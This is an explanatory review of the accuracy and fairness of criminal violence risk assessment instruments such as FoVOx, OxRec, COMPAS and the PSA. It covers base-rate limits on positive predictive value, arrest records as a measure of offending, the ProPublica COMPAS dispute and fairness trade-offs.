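FoVOx, a Swedish calculator that estimates the risk of a violent offence after discharge from forensic psychiatric care, was less accurate on new patients than on those its designers used to build it. Its AUC on the original group was 0.77. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, applied it to 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023, and the AUC fell to 0.69 at one year and 0.71 at two. Luck in the original data may explain only some of the drop, because the original group, unlike the new one, also included people treated in prison.

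Sivak and colleagues then built an updated version, FoVOx2, which adds facts such as personality disorder and treatment with the antipsychotic clozapine. They present its AUC of 0.77 as an improvement on the original. But they tested FoVOx2 on the 906 patients used to build it, many of whom were also in the group of 767, whereas the original was tested on new patients. The original also had an AUC of 0.77 on the patients used to build it. To estimate how much of the new result was luck, the researchers refitted the model on 500 random resamples of the data. This reduced the C-index, a related measure of ranking, from 0.75 to 0.72. That is still higher than the original's 0.69 on new patients, so FoVOx2 may well be a real improvement, but probably a smaller one than the AUCs suggest.

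Small samples also make estimates of accuracy less precise. Suppose an instrument's true AUC is 0.65 and one in five people reoffend. By a standard formula, about 95% of studies with 100 participants would report an AUC between 0.51 and 0.79. With 2,000 participants, the range narrows to between 0.62 and 0.68. Small studies are as likely to underestimate the AUC as to overestimate it, so they don't inflate the average by themselves, but they do if researchers publish the high estimates and leave the low ones unpublished.

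The evidence of publication bias is suggestive at best. Au and colleagues found mild signs that small studies with poor results for the VRAG-R were missing. The sentencing review found no clear publication bias across all the instruments, though small studies of Static-99 typically reported higher AUCs than large ones.

Designers also tend to get better results with their own instruments than other people do. A pooled comparison of nine common instruments used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a reoffender gets the label divided by the odds that a non-reoffender gets it. The ratio was 6.2 in studies that a designer co-wrote and 3.1 in independent studies. At a cut-off that labels half of the non-reoffenders, an instrument with a ratio of 6.2 would label 86% of reoffenders, and one with a ratio of 3.1 would label 76%.

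This authorship effect may arise because designers train their assessors better and follow the manual more closely, in which case their results show what the instrument can do when used carefully. Designers may also be reluctant to publish a failure, and some earn money from manuals and training. The size of the effect is uncertain because designers contributed only about a tenth of the samples, and because the effect was no longer clear when people rated moderate risk were counted as low risk. None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator of the instrument among their authors declared this as a conflict of interest.

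The effect isn't inevitable. Helmus, who had helped revise Static-99, co-wrote the larger study of its calibration, and that study had the least favorable calibration result in the sentencing review.

Reviewers also rated 14 of the 16 large independent sentencing studies as having a high risk of bias, along with 49 of the 50 studies of discharged patients and all 15 VRAG-R studies. These ratings need some care, because one bad answer on the checklist can be enough to put a study in the high-risk category. Fazel and colleagues acknowledged that the checklist was written for medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. For example, it marks a study down when earlier violence helps to predict later violence, which is hard to avoid in this field. Other faults are more serious. For instance, ten of the 16 sentencing studies could generally count new offences only in the state where the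 person had been released, so people who reoffended only in another state were recorded as not reoffending.

The gap between apparent and tested accuracy is widest for violent extremism instruments, which professionals use to judge whether someone might carry out a terrorist attack. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 studies of six instruments, with a total of 1,106 participants. For the TRAP-18, a structured professional judgement instrument, the pooled correlation between ratings and outcomes was 0.62. With equal numbers of attackers and non-attackers, that would correspond to an AUC of about 0.87, far higher than any in the table of pooled results.

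But none of the 20 studies tested a prediction, because the outcome was already known when the researchers looked back at the person's history, often through news reports and biographies. Journalists investigate the life of someone who has killed people much more thoroughly than the life of someone who hasn't, so the attacker's file is likely to contain more warning signs even if the two lives were similar. The results also varied widely between studies. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend one instrument over another based on this evidence, though they thought professionals could still use the factors as checklists. Their search ended in December 2021, so later studies may be better.

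### Do instruments built on national registers do better?

Sweden gives every resident a personal identity number, which lets researchers link convictions to hospital records, employment and deaths for the whole country. Instruments built from these linked records avoid some of the usual faults because their samples can be large and their designers publish the formula and report calibration.

OxRec, which estimates the risk of reoffending after prison, had an AUC of 0.76 for violence when its designers validated it in Sweden. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tried it on 1,770 people and got 0.71. That is respectable for a different country, and it is also about where the older instruments are. (How OxRec performs in everyday use is another matter, which comes up later.)

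The designers' involvement matters here too. Seena Fazel, who led the 2012 and 2022 reviews and was senior author of the review of discharged patients, also helped create OxRec, FoVOx and OxMore. He co-wrote the English OxRec study and both FoVOx papers. That doesn't make the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat them, for reasons given in the reviews.

OxMore, the newest of the three, is meant to keep risk scores from going out of date, a fault that most validation studies cannot detect. A probation officer may assess someone on the day of sentence and still be relying on the score two years later. By then, a person who has stayed out of trouble is less likely to reoffend than at the start, even if nothing else about them has changed. In *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues (2025) used records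 of 59,676 people to build and test OxMore, which recalculates the risk every month for three years. It takes account of time without an offence and of recent events such as a head injury, an overdose or being the victim of an assault.

They built the model on 43,192 of these people and tested it on the remaining 16,484, who lived in other parts of Sweden. Its C-index was 0.75 for violence and 0.72 for any offence. A version that used only the facts known at sentencing scored 0.73 and 0.69, so monthly updating improved the ranking only slightly.

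The difference in calibration was much larger. The version fixed at sentencing was accurate at first but increasingly overestimated risk, for people at every level of predicted risk. Most of the correction came from counting offence-free time, since a model that did this without tracking any new events was almost as well calibrated. The test covered the same country, registers and years, so it is unknown how well the exact percentages would apply elsewhere. The overestimation is likely to affect any instrument that gives no credit for offence-free time. Yukhnenko and colleagues named OASys as an existing instrument that does.

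## Why is a "high risk" label usually wrong when violence is rare?

When violence is rare enough among the people assessed, most of those an instrument labels high risk may never go on to commit violence, even if the instrument ranks people fairly well and its predicted risks match the observed rates. A label counts as "wrong" here if the person has no new violent arrest, even if they belong to a riskier group than average.

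### How the base rate limits a label

Suppose 30 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for a new violent offense if released, a base rate of 3%. An instrument labels 40% of those 30 as high risk and 10% of the other 970, so it is four times as likely to label someone in the first group (a likelihood ratio of 4). That produces 12 correct labels and 97 wrong ones, which means 11% of the labels are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV). Most of the labels are wrong because the second group is about 32 times as large as the first, which more than offsets its lower labeling rate.

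The calculation works for any numbers. Call the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Among N people, there are N × p × s correct labels and N × (1 − p) × f wrong ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a label is right:

odds that a label is right = [p / (1 − p)] × [s / f]

The formula is Bayes' theorem written in odds. The first bracket is the odds of violence before the label is known, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying them gives the odds of violence for someone labeled "high risk", and dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives the PPV. In the example, the odds are 0.031 × 4 = 0.124, so the PPV is 0.124 ÷ 1.124, or about 11%.

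A label is right at least half the time only if those odds are at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − p) / p. At a base rate of 3%, that is 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so an instrument can reach that ratio only by wrongly labelling very few people. The instrument in the example caught 40% of the violent group and wrongly labelled 97 of the other 970 people. With the same sensitivity, it could wrongly label at most 12 of them if its labels were to be right at least half the time.

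Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The instrument in the example fails this standard, because calling all 1,000 defendants safe would be right 970 times, while following the labels would be right 885 times. Following a label adds correct decisions only if its PPV is above 50%. But this way of counting treats missing a violent offender as no worse than wrongly labeling someone high risk. Few judges would agree, so an instrument can fail the standard and still be useful.

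### How far short current instruments fall

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applied the formula to violence before trial. He put the share of released defendants arrested for a violent felony at 2 to 5% in most American jurisdictions, and often below 2% in places such as New York City. He acknowledged that the formula is standard in epidemiology, and that his contribution was to compare the likelihood ratio it requires with the ratio current instruments achieve, which he estimated at about 2 to 6.

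He used a PPV of 50% as his benchmark because it matches the everyday idea of "more likely than not", though he did not claim that the law on detention sets that figure. The table shows the ratio needed to reach a PPV of 50% and the PPV that a ratio of 4 produces.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% | PPV if the ratio is 4 | Number needed to detain if the ratio is 4 | Number needed if people are detained at random |
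|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 4% | 26 | 100 |
| 3% | 32 | 11% | 9 | 33 |
| 5% | 19 | 17% | 6 | 20 |
| 17% | 5 | 45% | 2 | 6 |

At a base rate of 3%, a court that detained everyone labeled high risk would hold nine people for each one who would otherwise have had a new violent arrest. The last column shows that the instrument still does far better than picking people at random.

Pollanen based the estimate of 2 to 6 partly on inference from published AUCs and partly on one direct calculation, for COMPAS. The data come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), in which the American news organisation followed people scored in Broward County, Florida, for two years. Using records of 4,743 of them, Pollanen found that 39.6% of those with a new violent arrest had been labelled high risk for violence, compared with 9.2% of the rest. That is a likelihood ratio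 of 4.3 (95% interval 3.1 to 5.8). The base rate was 17.3%, and the PPV was 47%.

These figures probably overstate COMPAS's accuracy. Barenstein (2019) noted in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the file with 4,743 people leaves out everyone whose only new arrest was for a non-violent offence. They belong in the count because they had no new violent arrest, and leaving them out makes the base rate too high. The likelihood ratio is probably too high as well, because people who commit further non-violent offences tend to score higher than people who commit none, so many of those left out would have been false positives.

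ProPublica's own table for violence includes these people. It covers 6,454 people, of whom 11.4% had a new violent arrest. The likelihood ratio there is only 1.9, though ProPublica's cut-off was also looser, counting medium scores as well as high ones.

Pollanen acknowledged that one Florida county is thin evidence for a national claim. But the PSA's violence flag in Harris County, Texas, had a likelihood ratio of 2.2, which is also near the bottom of his range. At a base rate of 3%, that ratio means about 6% of flagged people would reoffend violently, so a court that held everyone flagged would hold about 16 people for each violent reoffender. Adding the Harris County data would therefore strengthen his conclusion.

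### The same score with a different base rate

ProPublica reported that COMPAS was right about 61% of the people it rated medium or high risk for any new offence, but only 20% of those it rated medium or high risk for violence. The percentages differ because 45% of people had a new arrest of some kind and only 11% were arrested for a violent offence. The two ratings were almost equally good at distinguishing people who were rearrested from those who weren't, with likelihood ratios of 1.94 for any offence and 1.89 for violence.

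A mistake in ProPublica's data shows the same effect. Its reporters wanted people they could follow for two years, so they dropped anyone scored after 1 April 2014 who had not reoffended, but they kept the 998 who had. When Barenstein removed these extra reoffenders, the two-year reoffending rate for any offence fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The instrument and scores were unchanged, the false positive rate stayed at 32.3%, and sensitivity barely moved, but the PPV fell from 61% to 52%.

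The curve from which researchers calculate the AUC was practically identical before and after the correction. The AUC compares one randomly chosen reoffender with one randomly chosen non-reoffender, so it always works with one of each, however many more non-reoffenders there are. A judge looking at a list of labelled people faces the real mixture. Pollanen estimated that an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 has a PPV of about 70% when half the group reoffends, 25% when a tenth does and 10% when 3% do. (Those figures let the likelihood ratio rise a little as the base rate falls. If it stayed the same, the last PPV would be about 7%.)

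### Why rescaling the scores does not help

Recalibrating an instrument adjusts its predicted risks to match the rates that researchers observe. This is worth doing when the predicted risks are too high, as they were for Static-99, but it doesn't change who ranks above whom.

Pollanen proved that recalibrating the scores doesn't change the likelihood ratio if people stay in the same order and the cut-off is rescaled to match. The same people are still above the cut-off, so sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, and so does the likelihood ratio. If a court instead keeps the cut-off fixed at a predicted risk of 10%, recalibration may change who gets the label. But the court could have picked out the same people by moving the cut-off on the old scores.

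The proof covers a single rescaling applied to everyone. Recalibrating separately for men and women can change the order, and may help. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. But correcting for this difference adds a new fact about each person, their sex, because rescaling alone can't separate two people who have the same score.

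### Why an earlier review found two people held, not nine

Fazel and colleagues' 2012 review reported a median number needed to detain of two for violence, compared with Pollanen's nine, mostly because the base rate was higher. Nearly a quarter of the people in the review offended over an average of about four years, and in the samples that measured violence the median base rate was 32%. At that rate, detaining people at random would mean holding about three for each violent reoffender, and the instruments reduced this to about two.

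The labels in the review were weaker than those in Pollanen's example. They also covered people rated moderate risk, and their likelihood ratio was only about 1.4 (a sensitivity of 92% divided by a false positive rate of 64%, though these are medians from different samples). In a group with a base rate of 3%, the same labels would give a number needed to detain of more than 20. A low number needed to detain can therefore result from either an accurate instrument or a high rate of violence in the group.

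Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, made a similar comparison for the VRAG. Using its accuracy in one validation study, he calculated that if 17% of patients were violent, a hospital would detain 3.5 people for each one who would be violent. At 3.6%, the six-month rate of serious violence in a large American trial of antipsychotic drugs, it would detain 15. Raising the instrument's sensitivity by a fifth lowered that second number only to 13 (the usual formula gives about 12).

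The number needed to detain also does not account for how long people are held. To prevent the offences in the 2012 review, an institution might have to hold two people for four years each, a total of eight years. Nine defendants held for four months each before trial would spend a total of three years in detention. Measured by time, the pretrial label looks better than the comparison of nine with two suggests, though seven more people who would not have been violent are locked up, each for a shorter time.

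### Where the argument is open to challenge

A court could try to improve the PPV by raising the cut-off, since people with very high scores usually have a higher rate of violence than people just above the line. But the label would then miss most of the people it is meant to find. Suppose that the scores of people who reoffend violently and people who don't follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.70, which is better than the 0.64 to 0.66 that Pollanen quoted for the PSA's predictions of violence in Kentucky. At a base rate of 3%, a cut-off with a likelihood ratio of 4 would catch about 15% of violent reoffenders. A cut-off strict enough to make the label right a quarter of the time would catch about one in 200, and one that made it right half the time would catch about one in 50,000.

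Real scores don't follow such neat curves, so the last figure shouldn't be taken literally. The PSA's violence scale has only eight possible totals and may have no cut-off anywhere near that strict.

Selective labels are a more serious problem. Researchers calculate base rates from people whom judges released, and judges try to detain the most dangerous, so the rate among all defendants is probably higher. This makes Pollanen's analysis less conservative, not more as he said, because a higher base rate lowers the likelihood ratio that an instrument needs. His figures may therefore overstate the gap.

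But they would have to be far off to change the conclusion. Even if the base rate were 6% rather than 3%, the required ratio would be about 16. A ratio of 6, the top of Pollanen's range, would be enough only if the base rate were at least about 14%.

Some evidence from San Francisco suggests how much detained people differ from released people, at least on the facts that the PSA measures. Skog and Lacoe (2021), in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, reported that nearly a third of people detained until their case ended had the violence flag, compared with 12% of those released. If flagged and unflagged people in San Francisco had new violent arrests at the same rates as in Harris County, the rate would be about 4.4% for the released group and 5.8% for the detained group. Judges also know things that the PSA leaves out, such as a specific threat against a witness, so the real difference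 could be larger.

The number needed to detain is also correct only if detention prevents the offence. Detention may only delay the offence, or the person may assault someone in jail. Time in jail can also affect how likely someone is to offend after release. If detention prevented only half of the violence it was meant to, the court in the example would hold 18 people per offence prevented. On the other hand, detaining someone may prevent more violence than the arrest figures suggest, because one person may commit several violent offences and some violence never leads to an arrest.

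Risk assessment instruments can still be useful for predicting more common outcomes. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) studied the PSA in 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. About 24% of defendants missed court, 20% had some new criminal activity and 6% had new violent activity. Among people with the highest score for missing court, 51.5% did miss it, so a "high risk" label that covered only that group would have been right slightly more than half the time. That result corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 3.4. At the 6% base rate for new violent activity, a label with the same ratio would be right about 18% of the time.

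In New Mexico, the PSA was also less accurate at predicting violence than at predicting the other two outcomes. Part of the reason may be that the court sees only a yes-or-no flag for violence, which carries less information than a score from 1 to 6.

Replacing the instrument with a judge's own opinion doesn't avoid the problem either, because the formula applies to any way of sorting people into two groups. A judge's instinctive decisions about whom to detain also have a likelihood ratio, although usually nobody measures it.

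### What a weak label can still justify

Whether a PPV of 11% is good enough depends on what happens to the other 89%. At that rate, about nine people are labeled high risk for each one who is later violent. That ratio might be excellent in medicine. Pollanen noted that doctors give an effective treatment to between 3 and 100 patients for each one who benefits, so nine would be near the better end of the range. But patients take treatment for their own good and can usually refuse it, whereas a detained defendant loses his freedom for other people's protection.

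Milder measures need a less reliable label because each mistake does less harm. Pollanen said that his results do not rule out using predictions for measures that don't take away anyone's liberty. The organisation behind the PSA has also moved towards milder measures. According to Skog and Lacoe, it has replaced the framework that San Francisco uses with one that no longer has the option "Release Not Recommended".

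But a milder measure may also prevent less violence. San Francisco's minimum level of supervision requires a released defendant to phone in twice a week. Suppose, for illustration, that this prevents one in five violent offences. With a PPV of 11%, staff would need to supervise about 45 people to prevent one offence, which means roughly 1,500 phone calls over four months. Many people would accept that many calls to prevent a serious assault, but far fewer would accept detaining nine people for the same result. The calls would not be justified if they prevented no violence, however accurate the label was.

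Judges can weigh these consequences only if they know how often the label is right. Pollanen proposed printing on the report itself that such a label is correct about one time in nine. Severson and colleagues recommended that New Mexico keep using the PSA, but they also wanted judges to get more information about uncertainty, particularly for violence.

Pollanen went further and recommended that courts not use a high-risk label for violence to support high-confidence decisions to detain if its PPV is below 20%. He did not derive that threshold, and a court could reasonably choose another. At New Mexico's base rate of 6%, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 4 to reach a PPV of 20%, nearly twice the ratio for the PSA's flag in Harris County.

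## What do arrest records leave out, and do errors fall equally on all groups?

Researchers usually measure how often a "high risk" label is right by counting later arrests or convictions, which miss some offenders and include some innocent people. These errors matter most when they are more common in one group than in another, because they can then make an instrument look fairer or less fair than it is.

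### Arrest is not the same as offending

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes criminal risk assessment as predicting rearrest, a missed court date or a new conviction. Definitions of reoffending vary. In a Utah trial of the PSA that *Triage Score* (2026) draws on, "new criminal activity" meant an arrest or citation for any offence that could lead to incarceration. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines the RisCanvi instrument used in Catalan prisons, counts people as reoffenders if they return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. Someone arrested for shoplifting and then fined would be a reoffender under the Utah definition but not the Catalan one.

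All these definitions miss people whom the police never catch. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, usually by arresting someone. Those percentages cover only reported crimes.

Labels for rare violence are probably right more often than arrests suggest. In Harris County, 10% of people with the PSA's violence flag were later arrested for a violent offence. If everyone who was violent committed one offence and had a 46% chance of arrest for it, about 22% of flagged people would have been violent, and the flag would still be wrong almost four times in five. Flagged people would be nearly three times as likely as unflagged people to be violent, the same ratio as for arrests.

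That calculation assumes that police catch the same share of offenders everywhere. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates are 10% and 5%. An instrument that predicts arrests accurately would estimate twice the risk for people in the first neighbourhood as for people in the second, although they offend equally often. A validation study that relied on the same arrest records would not reveal this error.

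In the United States, the usual concern is that police arrest Black people more readily. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) note ample evidence of this for drug and traffic offences, where officers go looking for crime. Researchers therefore often prefer to use arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. To test whether these arrests are a fair measure, Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. They compared how often an arrest followed across racial groups.

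Within a state, Black and white offenders were about equally likely to be arrested for murder and rape. For assault and robbery, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, and that people in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods may be less willing to help the police.

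These results cover only crimes known to the police, and the effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes the statistical model included. Still, they rule out a simple correction to arrest records, which probably exaggerate Black people's share of drug offending but may understate their share of assaults and robberies. Arrest rates also differ between types of crime, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that instruments may severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for some groups, such as sex offenders.

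### When a decision hides or changes the outcome

Even perfect policing would not reveal what detained people would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this problem, known as selective labels, with bail decisions.

Suppose that 100 defendants have the same high score. Forty of them have threatened a witness, which the instrument doesn't record, and the judge detains those 40. Of the 60 whom the judge releases, six are arrested for a new violent crime, so the recorded rate is 10%. If 12 of the detained defendants would also have been arrested for one had they been released, the real rate for this score is 18%. If only four would have been, the threats didn't help predict violent arrests, and the real rate is 10%. The records are the same in both cases, and on their own they show only that the real rate is between 6% and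 46%.

Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't narrow that range, so researchers have to add an assumption. In Utah, the research team obtained everything the judges had seen, including the sworn statement in which the police officer explained the arrest. If two defendants look alike in all of those papers and a judge released only one, the released person's outcome can stand in for the other's. (Other researchers have worked around the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.)

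A score can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an instrument correctly gives each of 100 people on probation a 40% risk of reoffending, and their scores get them places on a treatment programme that prevents a quarter of the offences. Thirty of them then reoffend instead of 40. In a validation study, the instrument would appear to have overestimated their risk, and the ten people the programme helped would count as errors. If the designers then adjusted the instrument to fit these results, similar people would get lower scores and could miss out on the programme.

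Supervision can also make a prediction look more accurate than it was. A probation officer who visits someone with a high score every week and tests them for drugs will discover offences that would go unnoticed in someone with a low score. Which effect is larger depends on what the high score leads to. Treatment or close supervision might explain part of the overestimate in the large Static-99 study, but comparing predicted and recorded rates can't show how much.

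*Triage Score* proposes a "counterfactual" instrument as a solution. It aims to estimate what would happen to a person under a particular decision, rather than predict what happens under the decisions officials usually make.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica reported, based on its Broward County data, that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The table shows ProPublica's results for any new offence. Medium and high scores both count as "high risk", and the base rates are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

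| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have been labelled low risk. COMPAS does not use race, but it uses facts that differ between the groups on average, such as age and criminal history.

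Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied with a 37-page critique. It argued that the right test was whether a label was correct equally often for both groups, and the PPVs of 63% and 59% are close. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the data and came to a similar view. (Lowenkamp had worked on the PSA.) They found an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. At each level of risk, rearrest rates were also similar:

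| COMPAS label | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues argued that psychologists normally consider a test biased if the same score means different things for different groups, and that one group's higher average score is not enough to show bias. COMPAS is biased by sex under this standard, because women with high scores reoffended much less often than men with high scores. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

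Some of the other objections were weaker. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as high risk inflated the false positive rate. It did, but the racial gap doesn't depend on it. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger gap in relative terms. Flores and colleagues also objected that the scale was designed for people on probation or parole, not people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which used it before trial, but it doesn't show that ProPublica miscounted. Barenstein later found an error in ProPublica's data that raised the base rates, but it had little effect on the false positive rates.

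ProPublica also made a mistake in its reply, *Technical Response to Northpointe*. It concluded from the lower likelihood ratio for Black defendants that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Its own table shows the reverse, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending, compared with 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants. The difference arose because the base rate of reoffending was higher for Black defendants.

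### Why the two kinds of equality conflict

The main figures on both sides were correct. Chouldechova showed that both could be, by rearranging the formula for the odds that a label is right. With those odds written as PPV / (1 − PPV), solving for the false positive rate f, where p is the base rate and s the sensitivity, gives:

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × s

If a label is right equally often in two groups, the middle bracket is the same for both. If their base rates differ, the first bracket also differs, so the groups can't have both the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate.

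Suppose that there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and that 500 people in group A and 200 in group B reoffend. An instrument could label them in either of these ways:

| | Equal PPV: group A | Equal PPV: group B | Equal error rates: group A | Equal error rates: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 80 | 100 | 160 |
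| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 75% | 43% |

In the first version, a "high risk" label predicts the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get that label if they are in group A. In the second version, the error rates match, but a "high risk" label should worry a judge much more when the person is from group A. Both can happen even if nobody designed the instrument unfairly.

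In Broward County, the difference in base rates explains most, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates. If PPV and sensitivity had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS labelled 72% of Black reoffenders as high risk but only 52% of white reoffenders.

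Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: that scores be calibrated within each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that the same be true of people who don't reoffend. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the instrument predicts perfectly. They can come close to holding only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

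Designers can still choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the PPV for Black defendants at the white level of 59% and also lowered their false positive rate to the white level, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ a little, since even a small difference allows much more room to balance the error rates. One way is to use a different cut-off for each group, so a Black and a white defendant with the same score could get different labels.

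### Which equality matters?

The case for caring about false positive rates is strongest when a label leads to punishment. If every high-risk label in Broward County added 30 days in jail, then among people who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would spend an average of 13.5 extra days there and white defendants 7. The extra time would still harm those Black defendants even though high-risk labels were right as often for their group as for others.

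But a false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. If police started booking thousands of white people for trivial offences, and all of them had low scores and were not arrested again, the white false positive rate would drop. The racial gap would widen, though COMPAS would score every Black defendant the same as before. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He points out that much of the research, in describing a trade-off between two measures of fairness, assumes that both capture something important.

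Equal PPVs can also mislead because they are calculated from arrest records. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, an instrument could predict arrests equally well in both and still exaggerate how much more people in one of them offend. Chouldechova acknowledged that her analysis treats rearrest as if it were reoffending, and that its findings could mislead if police catch one group's offenders more often. Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39% cover arrests for any offence, including drug offences, where this disparity in policing is most likely.

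The available evidence supports Flores and colleagues' finding that a COMPAS score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, but that does not settle whether a court should detain people because of their scores. In Chouldechova's model, the extra time one group spends in jail equals the gap in error rates multiplied by the extra penalty, so a county could reduce the harm by shortening the penalty, without changing the instrument. If a high-risk label added three days in jail instead of 30, the average difference would fall from about six days to less than one.

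### Can heavier policing make a label less reliable?

Policing affects both the facts that go into a score and the outcome. If police stop people in one neighbourhood more often, its residents will collect more arrests, pending charges and missed hearings, including residents who would never hurt anyone. Pollanen modelled this mathematically in his 2026 paper on rare violence.

The model has two groups, one of them more heavily policed, and an instrument that counts yes-or-no risk markers, such as an earlier arrest. Anyone with enough markers gets a high-risk label. Pollanen made four assumptions:

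- The two groups have the same base rate of violence.
- People who will be violent have the same chance of each marker in both groups.
- People who won't be violent have a higher chance of each marker in the more heavily policed group.
- Once a person's group and outcome are known, having one marker says nothing about whether they have another.

Sensitivity is therefore the same in both groups, but the false positive rate is higher in the more heavily policed one. This lowers that group's likelihood ratio and the highest PPV that any cut-off can reach there. Pollanen called this the "Surveillance Ceiling". He also proved that the ratio between the two false positive rates grows exponentially as the instrument adds more markers of the same kind.

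In Pollanen's numerical example, the instrument has ten markers and 3% of each group will be violent. He dropped the fourth assumption and let the markers be moderately correlated. People who won't be violent have a 15% chance of each marker in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed group. The false positive rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed group, and the PPVs are 64% and 11%, respectively. When he also gave violent people in the more policed group slightly more markers, the gap between the PPVs shrank from about sixfold to about fivefold.

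The direction of this effect is plausible, but Pollanen's example makes it implausibly large. The instrument in his example has a likelihood ratio of 57 in the less policed group, though he himself put the ratio for real instruments at about 2 to 6. The example therefore implies that an instrument could predict rare violence very well if policing were light, and the validation studies provide no evidence of this.

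Pollanen then looked for the pattern in the COMPAS data. Black defendants had an average of 3.5 risk factors and white defendants 2.0, a ratio of 1.8. Their false positive rates for violence were 14.2% and 4.9%, a ratio of 2.9. The second ratio was larger than the first, as the model predicts.

However, the check can't show that policing was the cause, because the model assumes equal base rates and Broward County's were unequal. In the file that Flores and colleagues used for violence, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new violent arrest. By Chouldechova's formula, that difference alone would make the false positive rate almost twice as high for Black defendants if PPV and sensitivity were the same for both groups. An instrument that counts risk factors would also tend to produce Pollanen's pattern whenever one group has more of them, whether because of policing or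 behaviour. Pollanen described the check as an illustration and said it did not identify the effect of surveillance.

In ProPublica's table for violence, the PPV was 21% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, so the labels weren't less reliable for Black defendants in these data either. The likelihood ratio was lower for Black defendants, as the model predicts, but it would also be lower if the labels were equally reliable for both groups and Black defendants had a higher base rate. A better test would compare people who offend equally often but live under different levels of policing, which would need a measure of offending that doesn't come from the police.

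### Indigenous prisoners in Canada

Courts have also had to decide what to do when nobody knows whether an instrument is accurate for a particular group. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged the federal prison service's use of five instruments, including the VRAG, Static-99 and the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. He argued that nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

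In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in Ewert's favour on the fairly narrow ground that the prison service had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had known about these concerns since 2000 and had kept using the instruments without researching whether the concerns were justified. The Court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the instruments were biased.

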